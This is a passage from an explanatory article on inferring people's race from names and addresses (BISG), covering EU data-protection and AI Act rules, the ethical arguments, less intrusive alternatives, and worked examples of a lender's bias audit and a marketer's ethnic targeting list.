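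BISG also has uses in elections outside lawsuits. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* used it to study who chooses the Los Angeles City Council. Hispanic people made up 47% of the city's residents but an estimated 33% of the voters who elected the current council, while White people made up 29% of residents and 43% of those voters. Some of the difference arises because children and noncitizens cannot vote. The researchers gave their findings to a city commission, which needed only the totals.

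### Inferred ethnicity in European Union law

European Union law regulates the prediction itself as well as its use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids processing "personal data revealing racial or ethnic origin", with some exceptions. A table showing that a district is 40% Turkish is not personal data, because it describes no identifiable person. The rule can apply once someone attaches that percentage to a named resident.

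The EU's Court of Justice has read "revealing" broadly. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. It held that a partner's name could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules for sensitive data applied. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A year later it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

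On this reading, a company that calculates people's probable ethnicity from their names and addresses is almost certainly processing sensitive data, even if many of its guesses are wrong. An ordinary delivery address is different because, although it could support a guess about ethnicity, treating every address as sensitive would make it unlawful to post a parcel without special permission. The Court has not settled how weak an inference can be and still make the data sensitive.

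A company that wants to make such predictions therefore needs an exception. The main ones are the person's explicit consent, a law that allows the processing for an important public interest, and research or statistics under a law with safeguards. None gives a private lender a general right to guess its customers' ethnicity, even for an audit.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking. An address is not such a characteristic, so BISG falls outside the ban. A model that estimates a neighbourhood's ethnic mix from houses and parked cars also falls outside it, because the model uses no biometric data and does not sort individuals. If the model also picked out pedestrians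 and guessed each one's race from their face, the ban would probably apply.

The AI Act's ban depends on the kind of data used rather than the harm. A landlord could reject the same family after software inferred their race from a photograph of their faces or from their surname and postcode. The Act bans only the first system, although the GDPR and anti-discrimination law restrict both.

Anti-discrimination law has already dealt with decisions about whole neighbourhoods. In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground in most areas but at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read easily. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on ethnic discrimination protected her because the measure affected her too. EU law also covers indirect discrimination,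 its equivalent of disparate impact, so she did not have to prove a racist motive.

Like American regulators, the EU faces the difficulty that developers cannot easily test for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity. The AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data, share it with nobody else, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

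The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this permission to other AI systems and to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The resulting amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments had both supported the stricter test during negotiations, so an auditor should plan to meet it. The permission concerns bias in AI systems and would not cover a marketer looking for customers of a certain ethnicity.

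### Arguments about inferring race

The best argument for predicting race is that some discrimination would otherwise stay hidden. For example, researchers discovered the racial gap in US tax audits only by inferring taxpayers' race. An organisation that refuses to make any estimate can't know whether its rules harm one group, so its refusal shields it from scrutiny as well as protecting its customers.

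But discrimination can be found in other ways. Campaigners can send pairs of matched applicants, one Black and one White, to the same lender and compare how it treats them. This measures disparate treatment directly, but it is slow and reveals little about automated rules. An auditor can also check the rules for anything that depends on location. A poor estimate can also reassure people wrongly, as when BISG made a lending gap look 43% smaller than photographs of borrowers did. The argument therefore justifies inference only when the likely error is smaller than the gap the auditor is looking for.

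The main objection is that predicting someone's race can override their refusal to consent. A loan applicant may leave the race question blank because they do not want the lender to know the answer. Defenders reply that an audit needs only totals and changes nothing for the individual. This is a good reply when applicants were never asked their race, but it is less convincing when they chose not to answer.

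An audit can still be useful if people are allowed to opt out, provided few do. Suppose 5% of a lender's Black applicants opt out, and the lender approves 60% of the rest. The approval rate for all Black applicants would then be between 57%, if the lender approved none of those who opted out, and 62%, if it approved all of them. If 40% opted out, the range would be 36% to 76%, which is too wide to be of much use. A lender could offer an opt-out and see how many people take it before deciding whether it needs a different method.

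Another objection is that racial labels make race look like a fixed trait that anyone can read from a person's surroundings. A Black resident of a mostly White suburb is labelled "White" because of the neighbours' race, which resembles the reasoning behind the lending maps of the 1930s. People's own answers also change with the categories on the form. An auditor can reply that discrimination often depends on how others see someone, and that studying it requires some categories. Using probabilities instead of labels helps, but only if they stay in the audit, because staff who see "82% Black" in a customer's record may treat the figure as a fact about that person.

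The same list of probable races that helps an auditor could also help someone send threats to one group. Refusing the auditor would not prevent this, because anyone can build a similar list with free software. But the auditor's file may also contain loan amounts, missed payments and telephone numbers. As with the census tables of Japanese Americans, a promise about the file's current purpose is not enough protection if the file still exists years later.

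### Asking, linking and publishing only totals

These arguments depend on whether a less intrusive method would work. The table compares three.

| Method | Accuracy | Consent | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Best for those who answer; biased if the others differ | Each person chooses | The organisation holds a list of reported race |
| Linking to self-reported records inside a secure agency | High for people whose records match | People answered the agency, but usually for another purpose | The organisation sees only totals; the agency holds a very sensitive file |
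| Predicting race, publishing group estimates and deleting individual probabilities | Varies, and hard to check | None, unless people can opt out | Brief, if the deletion is complete |

Asking people their race is usually the best choice where the law allows it, but the timing matters. The ten-block town's race-based lender approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black ones. If it asked people their race after deciding on their loans, and half of the approved applicants answered but only a quarter of the refused ones did, the approval rates among those who answered would be 89% and 75%. The gap would look like 14 points instead of 20. Asking everyone when they apply, and hiding the answers from the staff who make decisions, avoids this error.

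Under Regulation B, an American lender that asks borrowers their race as a self-test of its compliance gets some legal protection for the results, because the answers are new information. Analysing existing loan files does not qualify, so a lender that runs BISG on its old records may have to hand the results to someone suing it, which gives lenders a reason not to run the analysis. Lenders must keep the records of a self-test for 25 months before they can delete them.

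Linking works well for government programmes. An agency that already holds self-reported race could receive a lender's list, match the names, and return only the approval rate for each group, so the lender would never learn any customer's race. Some people would not match, though, and recent immigrants and people who move often are probably overrepresented among them. The method also depends on the agency keeping the data confidential. Congress lifted the census's confidentiality protections in 1942, and a later government could do the same.

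Publishing only group estimates is the most practical option for a company that has names and addresses but no record of the race people report for themselves. The company should calculate the probabilities on a separate computer, withhold results for very small groups, and delete each person's probabilities, including backups, when the audit ends. If it keeps the code and the version of the census tables it used, another auditor can repeat the work from the original loan files. The company must delay deletion if a court or regulator has ordered it to preserve evidence.

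If the company later needs to compensate people, it should not rely on the old predictions. Sending cheques to everyone predicted to be Black would miss many Black customers in mostly White areas and pay some White customers elsewhere. The company could instead write to everyone affected by the faulty rule and, if race matters to the payment, ask them to report their race.

### A lender's audit and a marketer's list

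Suppose an American car lender has 50,000 recent loans and wants to know whether Black borrowers pay higher interest than White borrowers with similar credit records. It has names and addresses but has never asked about race. Federal law allows the analysis. The CFPB's new rule weakens one reason for doing it, the risk of disparate-impact claims, but state law may still cover disparate impact, and disparate treatment remains illegal everywhere. Borrowers also have five years to sue under ECOA, and the courts may reject the rule in that time.

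The lender should first ask a random sample of borrowers their race as a self-test. If enough of them answer, the lender can use the sample to check whether BISG's errors are related to the interest people pay. It can then run BISG on all 50,000 loans and report a range based on weighting and regression. Before seeing the results, it should decide what size of gap would lead it to change its pricing, because otherwise the borrowers take on a privacy risk and may get nothing in return.

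Under those conditions, the audit is justified. The borrowers did not consent to it, but the lender treats none of them differently because of the prediction, and borrowers harmed by its pricing may benefit. The case would be much weaker if the lender wanted to add the probabilities to its customer database "for future use". It would also be weaker if the lender could answer the question from the sample alone, because it would then have no need to predict anyone else's race.

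Now suppose a marketer asks for the names and addresses of everyone with at least a 70% chance of being Black, to send them offers of high-interest car loans. The request depends on treating individuals differently because of their predicted race. Courts call steering minority borrowers towards abusive loans *reverse redlining*, and have allowed claims against it under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. Good Morning America reports that the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit against the CFPB fear a related practice, arguing that its rule will make it easier to market ordinary loans mainly to White neighbourhoods and leave others to high-cost lenders.

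A use that harms people because of their race should be rejected, even if the predictions improve. If a landlord hides a flat listing from people in mostly Black blocks, for example, more accurate data would only expose more Black residents to that harm.

The decision is harder when the product is harmless. If the marketer sells hair products designed for Black customers, no general federal law forbids the list, but some state laws restrict it. Colorado's privacy rules treat an inference about someone's race as sensitive and generally require consent, although the state's draft insurance rule would have insurers infer race for testing. In the EU, the marketer would need explicit consent under the GDPR, and online platforms may not target advertisements using profiles based on ethnicity at all.

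The hair-product list is still hard to justify, because the marketer can reach the same customers by advertising in magazines and shops they already use, or by inviting people to join a mailing list. A race-based file would help the marketer sell a few more bottles, but a later buyer of the file could use it to market the high-interest loans.
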